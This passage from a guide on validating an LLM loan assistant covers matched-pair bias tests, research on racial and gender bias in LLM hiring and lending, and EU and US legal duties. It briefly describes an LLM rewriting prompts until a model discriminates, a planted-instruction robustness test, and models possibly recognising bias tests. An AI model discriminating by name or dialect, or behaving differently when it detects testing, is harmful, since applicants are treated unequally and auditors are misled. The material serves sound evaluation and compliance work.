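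An analysis can also include answers whose match is missing. When the same researchers reworded their instructions for a subset of applications, Black candidates' ratings appeared to fall by 0.32 points. However, the subset did not contain the same applications for every group, and on shared applications the effect was only 0.01. If one answer in a pair is missing, the validator should therefore report the missing answer and leave the whole pair out of the comparison.

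### Testing the difference

Suppose the validator runs 500 pairs and the recommendation differs in 44. In 30 of these, only the first name gets "approve", and in 14, only the second does. The net gap is (30 − 14)/500, or 3.2 percentage points. McNemar's test ignores the 456 pairs with the same result and asks whether the other 44 split more unevenly than coin tosses would:

χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (30 − 14)² / 44 = 5.8

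This gives a *p*-value of about 0.016. Gao and colleagues use a more conservative version that subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it, which would give 0.024 here. The validator should choose the version before seeing the results.

The 95% margin is about 2.6 points, so the true gap could be from 0.6 to 5.8 points. With 500 different applicants in each group and approval rates near 30%, the margin would be about 5.7 points, and a gap of 3.2 points could not be distinguished from chance. Pairing removes the differences between applicants that cause most of that uncertainty.

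Some of the 44 differences arise because a recommendation can change when the same application is rerun. If this happens 3% of the time, it accounts for about 15 of the differences. These changes go in both directions equally often, so they make a real gap harder to detect but do not create one.

Many recent studies report gaps of around one point. At the same rate of disagreement, the validator would need about 6,900 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that size. At five cents a run and two runs per pair, this would cost $690. The test needs no expert labels, but it needs thousands of different applications, and rerunning a few hundred would not be enough.

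### What the experiments found

Early results in lending were poor. Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, the revised version of a 2024 study, took 1,000 real US mortgage applications and gave each one three different credit scores. They then labelled each version once as Black and once as White, and asked GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading OpenAI model, whether to approve the loan and at what interest rate. They repeated the test with names and cities instead of a stated race:

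| Signal | Effect on approvals | Effect on interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Race stated as Black | −8.5 points | +0.35 points |
| Distinctively Black name | −1.3 | +0.10 |
| City with the highest Black share in the state, against the lowest | Not significant | +0.06 |
| Race stated as Black, with an instruction to "use no bias" | About 0 | +0.14 |

Labelling an applicant as Black reduced approvals about as much as taking 120 points off a White applicant's credit score. The approval gap was largest for applicants with low credit scores, at 13.3 percentage points. All eight models that Bowen and colleagues tested in spring 2024 suggested higher interest rates for Black applicants. These models are now old, but the comparison between different signals of race is still useful. A validator who states the applicant's race may measure a much larger effect than one who uses only names.

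*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that instructions like "use no bias" can fail in realistic prompts. Models screened résumés, always with one of four anti-bias instructions. With a bare prompt, the gaps in interview recommendations were close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, location and a description of its culture, taken from Meta's careers page. With these details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended interviews for Black candidates 6 to 9 percentage points more often than for otherwise identical White candidates. In a small Mistral model, the gap rose from 2 points to 11.

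Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. Deleting the diversity language from Meta's text made little difference. Removing names would not have solved the problem either, because some models also favoured anonymous candidates who belonged to an alumni group of a historically Black college. None of this would have shown up in a test with a short, simple prompt, so the paired tests of the loan assistant need to include the bank's complete prompt and policy documents.

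Gao and colleagues used a bare prompt that asked the model to answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.1 points. The 13 later models either showed no clear gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points. Most also favoured women. The researchers describe this as a reversal between generations of models, but their evidence for the earlier generation comes from only one model.

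The most recent of these models may have smaller gaps. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* covers five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, in hiring, lending and medical triage. None of its 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple tests. For yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap for Black candidates was −0.2 points, with a margin from −0.5 to +0.2. This is good evidence that names don't have a large effect in these settings, although the paper used only 12 basic profiles in each field.

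Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, also found no gap in decisions when they gave Google's Gemma 3 12B 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications with Black and White names. (This is a preliminary draft by Bank of England staff and does not represent the Bank's views.) Inside the model, however, the difference between the two versions remained and grew from layer to layer. When they strengthened it in the middle layers, nearly all the affected decisions flipped, though mostly in one direction. They also had another LLM rewrite the prompt repeatedly, without explicitly asking for a biased outcome, until the model disadvantaged Black names. A bank cannot look inside an LLM it rents, but it can rerun the pairs whenever someone changes the prompt.

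Dialect is a different kind of signal because it affects the whole text. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with standard English versions that had the same intent. Three models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence, politeness and aggression. The African American English versions got worse ratings, and the gap grew when the models saw both versions together. Rating a tweet is very different from deciding on a loan, so the study is a reason to test applicants' letters in dialect, but it doesn't show what those tests would find. A speaker of the dialect should write the test letters, because a clumsy imitation could change the meaning.

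### Why the studies disagree

The same small model, Llama 3.1 8B, appears in four of these studies, with very different results:

| Study | Task | What differed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Choosing candidates for a phone interview | Name | Favoured Black names by 3.0 points |
| Tripathy and Buckmann | Approving mortgages | Name | No gap in decisions |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Approving mortgages | Neighbourhood, with its minority share stated | Denied the minority version more often, by up to 20.6 points |
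| Kondapally and colleagues | Rating tweets | Dialect | Gave African American English lower scores for intelligence and politeness |

These differences must depend a great deal on the task and the signal, because the model is the same and a change in training between generations cannot explain them. For example, Agarwal and colleagues gave the model the percentage of minority residents as a field in the application, which it can use far more directly than a name.

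Measured bias can also depend on whether a model assesses people one at a time or compares them. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) describes an earlier study in which two models preferred women when choosing between candidates but gave them lower salaries when assessing them one at a time. Lukk then had 14 models judge requests for charity. The models rated Black, Hispanic and Asian claimants slightly higher than White ones when they saw one request at a time, but ranked Asian claimants slightly lower when they saw several together. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* looked for this reversal in hiring, lending and triage but did not find it. Its rankings allowed ties, which may have hidden part of the effect.

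*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) identifies the wording of job adverts as another possible cause. But *Auditing the Use of Language Models* (2024) tested LLMs on applications for teaching jobs and found moderate race and gender gaps that mostly persisted when the researchers changed the application materials and the framing of the task. Nobody can yet predict the direction of a gap from the model's name and the type of decision. A published result for the bank's LLM, whether good or bad, is therefore poor evidence about the loan assistant.

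### Differences in what the system writes

Two applicants can get the same recommendation and very different letters. One might learn that paying off a $2,000 card balance would bring her under the debt limit, while the other learns only that the application "does not meet our criteria". *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) proposes using pairs to compare the quality of advice as well as refusals. For the loan assistant, the validator can measure several features of the text:

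| Feature | Measure for each version | Test on the pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Number of words | Wilcoxon signed-rank |
| Content | Number of policy facts or reasons | Wilcoxon signed-rank |
| Advice | Whether it tells the applicant how to qualify | McNemar |
| Refusal | Whether the system declines to answer | McNemar |
| Tone and overall quality | Which version a reader prefers | McNemar, without the ties |

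Agarwal and colleagues used the Wilcoxon test to compare the number of reasons for denial. The test ranks the differences within pairs by size and checks whether the large ones mostly favour one group.

Before tone and quality are compared, someone has to remove names, pronouns and other clues to the group from both texts. Otherwise a human reader's or LLM judge's bias could affect the result. Suppose lending experts compare 200 pairs of reasons. They prefer the first group's version in 70 pairs and the second group's in 45, and see no difference in 85. McNemar's test on the 115 clear preferences gives a *p*-value of about 0.02, so the assistant probably writes better reasons for the first group.

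A validator who drops refusals can distort the other results. In the study by Bowen and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus answered almost every prompt describing the applicant as White but only 74% of those describing the applicant as Black. It also approved Black applicants less often among the applications it answered. A bank that looked only at completed answers would have missed about a quarter of the Black applicants.

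Differences in wording can also come from the test itself. Keita and colleagues gave the female versions of résumés words such as "empathetic" and the male versions words such as "decisive". Five older models described the women as warmer and the men as more assertive, but most of the difference disappeared when the researchers discounted the words they had inserted. The same models estimated 1.0% to 2.8% higher salaries for the male versions. In a follow-up on 300 résumés that used the same descriptions for both versions, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in some models.

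A summary can misrepresent an applicant without sounding hostile. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that six open models tended to continue African American English text in standard English. This tendency was strongest with double negatives such as "ain't nobody". If the loan assistant quotes an applicant's letter, the validator should check that the quotation matches the original.

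Averages can also hide changes to individual cases. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), a study of LLM-written résumé summaries, found that changing the name greatly changed some candidates' scores even though the groups' averages were the same. In the loan example, if the 44 differences had split 22 to 22, McNemar's test would have found no difference between the groups, but 44 applications would still have had a different result under another name. The validator should compare that number with how many results change when the applications are rerun unchanged, and when names are swapped within the same group.

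### Stereotype benchmarks

Developers often report bias using standard sets of short questions. WinoBias contains sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients" and tests whether the model links the pronoun to the physician as readily when "he" becomes "she". CrowS-Pairs compares the probabilities a model assigns to the same stereotype about two groups, such as alcoholism among people who live in trailer parks and people who live in mansions. StereoSet tests which sentence a model scores as most likely to follow a mention of a group. BBQ contains questions that invite a stereotyped guess, such as whether a girl or a boy is better at maths.

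These tests are cheap to run and easy to compare, but few people use an LLM this way. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) checked whether such tests predict the bias found in more realistic tests, which they call RUTEd evaluations (for "realistic use and tangible effects"). They tested seven models for links between gender and occupation, using three short tests based on single sentences and three longer writing tasks. In the longer tasks, the models wrote bedtime stories, descriptions of typical product users and exercises for learners of English, about people in 40 occupations. They counted how often the main character was a man or a woman, and applied the same three measures of bias to the short and long tasks.

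Using the short tests to choose the least biased model worked no better than choosing at random. Of the three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, the middle one was the least biased on all three short tests, but in only two of the nine comparisons on longer tasks. A random choice would be right in three of the nine on average. Results also differed from one longer task to another, so a bank can't solve this by adopting a better general benchmark. The study is small, uses old models, and covers only gender and occupation.

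Later work supports this finding using different tests. Karvonen and Marks found gaps of up to 12 points in models that had looked fair in a simplified test. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) argues that multiple-choice questions are too limited to capture realistic conversations, and provides open-ended questions that people have checked. In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave seven models seven kinds of task about the same groups. When GPT-5.4 mini answered, it chose the stereotype 100% of the time in one task and 57% in another.

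Kumar and colleagues, who work for the vendor Enkrypt AI, conclude that models resist stereotypes when a question is obviously about bias. Their results partly contradict this, because the 100% came from one of the most obvious tasks. Their finding of large variation between tasks is better supported. They also found that models refused to link racial groups with negative descriptions 13.6% of the time, but with positive ones only 3.4% of the time, so a benchmark that used only negative descriptions would miss favourable stereotypes. A validator can use a vendor's benchmark scores to decide what to test, but not as evidence that the loan assistant treats applicants equally.

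### Objections to matched pairs

**Names signal more than ethnicity.** A name can also suggest education, income or citizenship, so a difference in results between names may not be due to ethnicity. Validators can reduce this problem by using many names matched for social class and by adding a second signal of ethnicity, such as membership of an organisation. They can also compare names of different social classes within one ethnic group to measure the effect of class alone. The distinction hardly matters for the bank's decision, though, because the application already states the applicant's income and debts, and the assistant has no good reason to guess them from a name.

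**Models may recognise the test.** Lukk asked models to divide $10,000 between claimants. When the requests differed only in the claimants' race, the typical model always split the money equally. When the requests also described different situations, it did so only 2% of the time, and the average gap between racial groups rose from $36 to $121. The equal splits could mean that models recognised a bias test and adjusted their behaviour, but equal treatment is also the right answer to otherwise identical requests. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, models ranked otherwise identical applications equally whether they differed in race or in a hobby.

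The loan assistant sees one application at a time, which avoids most of the problem if each version has its own session. For systems that rank applicants, the validator can give the applicants different qualifications and rotate the names so that each group gets each set of qualifications equally often. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* used this design and asked the models an open question about what the request was for. Only 2% of the answers described a bias test.

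**Equal treatment can coexist with unequal outcomes.** *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2025) found that automated underwriting systems that do not see race still approve minority applicants less often, largely because those applicants tend to have lower credit scores and higher leverage. Such a system would pass every test that changes only the applicant's name, so the validator also needs to compare outcomes between groups. Conversely, an assistant that penalises some names can still have equal approval rates if applicants with those names are better qualified.

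The matched-pair test can be used on LLMs with some changes. For a conventional credit score, changing the name is usually pointless, since the name is not an input and the validator can confirm this from the list of fields. Anything in the file may affect an LLM's output, so the test needs many names, the full production prompt and a baseline of unchanged reruns. McNemar's test can be used as it is. Comparing the written reasons is a new step, because a conventional credit score comes without any.

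## Turning legal duties into checks

The matched-pair test on the loan assistant found a net gap of 3.2 percentage points between two sets of names. Whether a gap like that breaks the law depends on where the bank lends and what it uses the assistant for. In the US it also depends on who runs the federal agencies. The validator can work through the question with the bank's lawyers in three steps:

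1. Find the laws that apply to this use in this place.
2. Break each legal duty into claims that could turn out to be false.
3. Decide whether a test, a document or a legal judgement could support each claim.

Suppose the bank lends to people in New Jersey and plans to use the same assistant at a branch in Ireland. US federal law and New Jersey law apply to the New Jersey customers, and the EU's AI Act applies to the Irish branch's customers. New York City's law on hiring tools does not apply, but it would if the bank used a similar assistant to screen people for jobs in the city.

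Article 15 of the AI Act illustrates the second and third steps. A high-risk system must reach "an appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout its life, and its instructions must state how accurate it is, according to the European Commission's *Article 15*. For the lending assistant, this gives four claims to check. The first, that it gives the right recommendation in 89% of cases, needs a test, and the earlier run of 500 applications supports it to within about 3 points. The second, that the instructions state this figure, can be checked by reading them. The third, that 89% is appropriate for lending, needs a legal judgement because the Act sets no number. The fourth, that the accuracy will last, needs monitoring after launch because no earlier test can establish it.

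### Why the loan assistant is high-risk in the EU

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI, imposes heavy duties on "high-risk" uses, and imposes much lighter duties on most others. It also covers companies outside the EU whose systems produce output for use there, so the bank can't avoid it by running the assistant from New Jersey. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, including hiring and evaluating the creditworthiness of individuals. The creditworthiness entry exempts fraud detection and doesn't cover loans to companies.

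Legislators put credit on the list because a credit assessment can decide whether someone gets money, housing, electricity or a phone contract, and can repeat old patterns of discrimination. They give these reasons in the preamble, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

The Act exempts some listed systems that perform a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but never systems that profile people. Profiling includes the automated evaluation of a person's economic situation, which the loan assistant performs, so a bank could not exempt it by arguing that it only does preparatory work for an officer. Adding harmless functions would not help either. The law firm William Fry reads the guidelines on classification as covering any system that evaluates creditworthiness, whatever else it does. A bank would have a much better case for exempting a tool that only checks whether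 an applicant attached a payslip.

### What the articles require

*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke, contains the current duties. Six articles matter most to a validator.

Article 9 requires a continuous process for managing risks, including the risks of foreseeable misuse. The provider must test the system against metrics and thresholds that it defined beforehand, which is also good practice.

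Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The provider must also check the data for biases. If a system does not involve training a model, these rules apply only to the test data. The bank did no training itself, but the vendor trained the LLM, and Article 10 does not make clear whether the assistant therefore counts as a system that involves training. The validator should ask the lawyers about this early.

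Under Article 12, the system must automatically record events so that people can trace what it did. Article 13 requires instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. These instructions are for the organisation that uses the system, not for loan applicants.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the officer be able to understand the assistant's limits, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. The provider must also design the system so that officers can stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. An override button that officers never press is weak evidence that the design meets this requirement.

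Article 15 also covers robustness and cybersecurity. High-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when people interact with the system. That seems to cover misspelled letters and missing pages. The article also names inputs designed to make a model err, which would include an instruction hidden in an applicant's letter. It is less clear whether the requirement to perform "consistently" means that the same application must get the same answer twice. The phrase "throughout their lifecycle" suggests stable performance over time, but a regulator could reasonably object to a recommendation that depends on chance. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

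### Providers and deployers

Most of these duties fall on the provider, which develops a system or has it developed, then sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. Because "putting into service" includes a company's own use, a bank that writes the prompt, builds the search and connects the tools is probably both provider and deployer of its loan assistant. The LLM's vendor is the provider of a general-purpose model, which has separate rules under the Act.

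If the bank bought a finished loan assistant from a software company, it would normally be only a deployer. It would then have a shorter list of duties under Article 26:

- follow the provider's instructions;
- give oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it;
- make sure that the input data under its control are relevant and sufficiently representative;
- monitor the system and report risks and serious incidents;
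- keep the logs under its control for at least six months, which banks do as part of their financial records;
- tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them.

Article 27 also requires an assessment of the system's effects on fundamental rights before first use. Few private companies have to do one, but lenders that evaluate individuals' creditworthiness do. The 2026 amendments let them reuse parts of the data-protection assessment that EU law already requires.

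Deployers often assume compliance is the vendor's job, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, which draws on work with companies preparing for the Act. They can describe their duties but can't show how staff use, monitor and log each system.

A deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, changes it substantially, or turns a general-purpose system to a high-risk use. The original provider must then cooperate with the new one. Under the amendments, this includes sharing technical documentation and known failure modes, and giving access for testing and validation. The original provider is exempt if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A company that supplies only a model or a tool must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and access it will give. The bank should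 read the vendor's terms before building anything. If they rule out credit decisions, the bank may end up with a provider's full duties and little of the information it needs to meet them.

### When self-assessment is enough

Providers of high-risk systems must carry out a conformity assessment before launch. For every Annex III use except biometrics, the provider does this without an outside body, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43* sets out. Following the steps Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the bank verifies its quality management system, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and checks that it designed, built and monitors the assistant as documented. The bank then signs a declaration of conformity, applies the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database.

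This procedure does not require the people who assess the system to be independent of those who built it, so under the AI Act the loan assistant's developers could assess their own work. A bank that wants independent validation has to base that requirement on its own policy or on banking supervision.

### Dates and standards

The high-risk duties for credit and hiring were due to apply from August 2, 2026. Less than a month before that, the EU postponed them in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law of July 8 that took effect on July 27. The main dates are now:

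| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2026 | Most general rules, including the duty to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, including credit and hiring |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover |

The chatbot rule does not depend on the high-risk list, so a bank whose assistant talks to customers already has to comply with it.

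The main reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A system that meets a harmonised standard, one that the EU has formally adopted for this purpose, is legally presumed to meet the matching requirement. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. For now, a bank has no official standard for how accurate or robust a system must be, and must justify its own thresholds.

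Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU mainly gave itself more time. That seems right for a validator, since the amendments moved the dates but left the duties above largely unchanged.

Systems already in use when the duties begin are also exempt until their design changes significantly. That could protect a conventional credit score for years, but an LLM-based assistant may lose the exemption quickly, because its vendor will eventually retire the model. Whether replacing the LLM is a significant design change is a legal judgement, but it would be hard to argue that it isn't, since the LLM reads the application and writes the recommendation.

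### COMPL-AI: from articles to benchmarks

Researchers had tried to fill the gap in standards before the first one appeared. The best-known attempt is COMPL-AI, published in 2024 by Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues from ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI. They derived technical requirements from six principles behind the Act, such as human oversight, robustness and fairness, and matched the requirements to existing benchmarks. They then ran the benchmarks on 12 LLMs and scored each result from 0 to 1. Claude 3 Opus had the best average, 0.89, but all 12 models are now old.

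The exercise showed that parts of the Act can be measured, and it exposed weaknesses in robustness and fairness that general rankings did not show. But a bank can't use a COMPL-AI score as evidence that its loan assistant complies. The benchmarks test only the LLM, while the high-risk duties apply to the whole system. The link between an article and a benchmark is also the researchers' interpretation, and no regulator has agreed that 0.89, or any other score, is enough. An average can also hide a failure, because a high score for privacy offsets a low one for fairness.

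Some requirements, such as explainability, had no suitable benchmark. Others had one that measures something rather different from the legal duty. For example, COMPL-AI tests for bias partly with the stereotype benchmark BBQ. The list of requirements is still a useful reminder of what to cover.

### US credit law after the CFPB's rule

US discrimination law distinguishes two kinds of claim. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex. Disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that harms one group more than others without a sufficient business reason. Matched pairs mainly help test for disparate treatment, and impact ratios for disparate impact.

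The main federal law on lending is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements through Regulation B. From 1977, Regulation B stated that Congress had intended an "effects test", meaning liability for disparate impact. On April 22, 2026, the CFPB published a rule, effective July 21, that removes the test and declares that ECOA does not allow disparate impact claims. The CFPB adopted the rule as proposed after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* links the rule to an April 2025 executive order directing agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their rules and enforcement.

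The change matters more for the loan assistant than for a mortgage system. Mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, but that law does not cover unsecured personal loans (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement*, 2026).

It is unclear whether the courts will accept the CFPB's interpretation, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. In October, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the lawsuit that Rouzer describes. It is the second against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. If a court strikes down the rule, lenders will not necessarily be liable for what they did in the meantime, because ECOA protects those who follow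 an official rule in good faith, even if it is later invalidated. This protection covers only claims under ECOA.

Disparate treatment remains illegal everywhere in the US. The CFPB now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). How this applies to an LLM is unsettled, because the bank may never have intended the 3.2-point gap between names. But once the validator reports the gap, launching the assistant unchanged would be much harder to defend, because the bank would know about it.

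### What the states still require

The CFPB's rule does not change state law. New Jersey has its own disparate-impact rule, so the impact ratio for customers there is still legally relevant. In September 2026, 14 state attorneys general issued guidance saying they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in lending, employment and other fields (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*).

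Such enforcement has reached automated lending. In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest. The attorney general alleged, among other things, that Earnest's automated underwriting had a disparate impact on Black and Hispanic applicants and that the company had failed to test its models for this. Earnest did not admit wrongdoing.

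For a national lender, calculating the ratios for all applicants and letting lawyers decide where they matter is usually simpler than testing each state separately. Some states may also have too few applicants for a separate test.

Colorado passed the broadest state AI law in 2024. It would have required developers and users of high-risk systems, including those for lending and hiring, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and required users to assess each system's impact. Legislators first postponed the law to June 2026 and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a narrower one that takes effect on January 1, 2027. The new law drops the duty of care and the impact assessments. It mainly requires telling people when an automated system materially influences an important decision about them and, if the decision is unfavourable, providing explanations, corrections and human review.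 A validator can therefore check notices and procedures, but the law does not itself require a bias test.

### Hiring and New York City's bias audits

Disparate impact has a firmer legal basis in hiring than in lending. Congress wrote it into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991, so a federal agency cannot remove it by changing a regulation. Under the 2025 executive order, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, has largely stopped pursuing disparate impact cases, but rejected candidates can still sue.

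New York City goes further and requires a test. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, bars employers from using an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool.

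The law sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.64 complies if it publishes the result, although a rejected candidate could then use that figure in a lawsuit under Title VII.

Two reviews suggest that few employers publish audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, where they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools do this, so an outsider can't tell whether an employer that publishes nothing is exempt or ignoring the law.

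The New York State Comptroller published the other review in December 2025. The city department responsible for enforcement had received only two complaints in about two years. It had examined 32 companies and found one case of possible non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 among the same companies. Enforcement that relies on complaints will probably miss most violations of this kind, because candidates seldom know that software rejected them.

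### The checks for the loan assistant

For the bank in New Jersey and Ireland, the main duties lead to these checks:

| Duty | Check | Evidence | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manage risks (AI Act, Article 9) | Each worst error on the scope sheet has a test and a limit set in advance | Document: dated test plan | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Use suitable data (Article 10) | The test cases cover every cluster of applicants, and the search index holds only the current policy | Test and document: counts per cluster, index contents | The quality of the vendor's training data |
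| Keep logs (Article 12) | The validator tries to reconstruct 50 random past recommendations | Test: number reconstructed | Even if all 50 succeed, up to about 6% of cases could lack a full trace |
| Inform users (Article 13) | The instructions give error rates, relevant group results and known weaknesses | Document: instructions | Whether officers read and understand them |
| Allow human oversight (Article 14) | Officers in a trial receive 40 wrong recommendations among many right ones | Test: number corrected | Whether officers stay as alert after a year |
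| Be accurate (Article 15) | The validator compares recommendations with the experts' answers | Test: weighted error rates with margins | Whether this accuracy is "appropriate" |
| Be robust and secure (Article 15) | The validator tries paraphrases, typing errors, missing pages and hidden instructions | Test: changed recommendations, successful attacks | The effect of attacks that nobody tried |
| Assess effects on rights (Article 27) | The bank completed the assessment before first use and included wrongly declined applicants | Document: assessment | Whether it foresaw the harms that matter |
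| Treat applicants alike (ECOA) | The validator runs matched pairs with the full prompt | Test: net gap with its margin | Signals nobody tested; whether a gap counts as intentional |
| Avoid unjustified disparities (New Jersey) | The validator compares approval rates and the developers look for fairer alternatives | Test and document: ratios, rejected alternatives | Whether a business need justifies the gap |

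Banks could easily skip the human oversight check, because a written procedure for officers to review every recommendation seems to cover it. But only a trial shows how many mistakes the officers catch. If they correct 20 of 40 planted mistakes, their true correction rate is probably between about 35% and 65%, which is imprecise but much more informative than the procedure. The trial must use invented or closed applications, so that no real applicant receives a planted wrong decision.

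### Where the duties pull apart

**Testing for bias and protecting sensitive data.** The AI Act requires providers to look for bias, but EU data-protection law places special restrictions on using data about ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, though not on data about sex or age. Under Article 4a, added by the 2026 amendments, providers of high-risk systems may use the specially restricted data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Deployers may do so too, under the same safeguards. Both must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough.

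This is a reason to start with matched pairs, because invented names reveal nothing about a real person. The bank may still need real data to compare groups.

Two of the safeguards complicate independent validation. The bank may not send the sensitive data to other parties or give them access to it, and it must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. On a strict reading, an outside validator could not see each applicant's ethnicity, and the bank could not send it to a vendor's LLM for analysis. The bank's own staff could instead run the validator's code to calculate the ratios and hand over only the group totals. Deletion would prevent anyone from repeating the test exactly, so the bank should keep the code, the method and the group totals, as long as these don't identify anyone.

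US law has a similar conflict, but Regulation B's limit on asking applicants about race has an exception for self-tests. A self-test is a study that a lender runs to check its own compliance and that produces information its loan files do not contain. If the lender corrects any likely violation, the results can also be privileged, which keeps them out of a lawsuit. A matched-pair test might qualify because it creates new data, but an impact ratio calculated from ordinary loan files would not. The bank's lawyers need to settle these questions before the test starts, because sharing the results too widely can forfeit the privilege.

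**Reducing a disparity and ignoring race.** In September 2026 the Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block New Jersey's disparate-impact rule, arguing that it pushes lenders toward race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The loan assistant's developers would face the same objection if they chose between two equally accurate prompts by comparing approval rates for racial groups.

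The objection is strongest against a lender that sets different approval thresholds for different groups, which is itself disparate treatment. It is weaker against a lender that chooses one prompt and applies it to everyone regardless of race. Until the courts decide, the validator should record the disparity, both prompts' error rates and the business reasons for the choice.

### A passed test is not compliance

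The four-fifths rule illustrates the difference between passing a check and meeting a legal duty. A ratio of 0.85 passes, but it can still support a disparate-impact claim if the gap is statistically significant and a fairer alternative would serve the business equally well. A ratio of 0.75 fails, but the practice may be lawful if the bank can justify it. The threshold helps an agency decide where to look, while a court weighs justifications and alternatives that the ratio does not measure.

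Checklists can also mislead by showing that a test was done without showing its result. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* turns the duty on accuracy and robustness into yes-or-no items, such as whether the provider has completed and recorded robustness tests. This is a sensible way to find missing evidence, but a bank could answer "yes" whether paraphrasing changed 1% of recommendations or 40%, so someone still has to read the report and judge the result.

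An assistant can also pass every test and still be unlawful, for example because the bank never registered it or told applicants about it. The validator should therefore report only what the evidence supports, such as "In 500 matched pairs, the first set of names received 3.2 points more approvals, with a margin of 2.6 points." A lawyer can use that finding, and should draw and sign any legal conclusion, such as "The assistant complies with fair-lending law."

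## Checking the reasons given for a decision

A US lender that refuses a loan has to tell the applicant the main reasons, or at least that the applicant can ask for them. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on this part of Regulation B, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system can't leave out a main reason, even if the applicant wouldn't see how it relates to repayment. The lender does not have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, and listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

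CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* includes two circulars on this duty, one about complex algorithms and one about sample forms. The agency withdrew both in May 2025. In the second, which Compliance Alliance reproduces, the agency told lenders not to pick a reason from the sample form unless it was the real one. The withdrawal did not change the regulation, so a bank still has to give accurate reasons.

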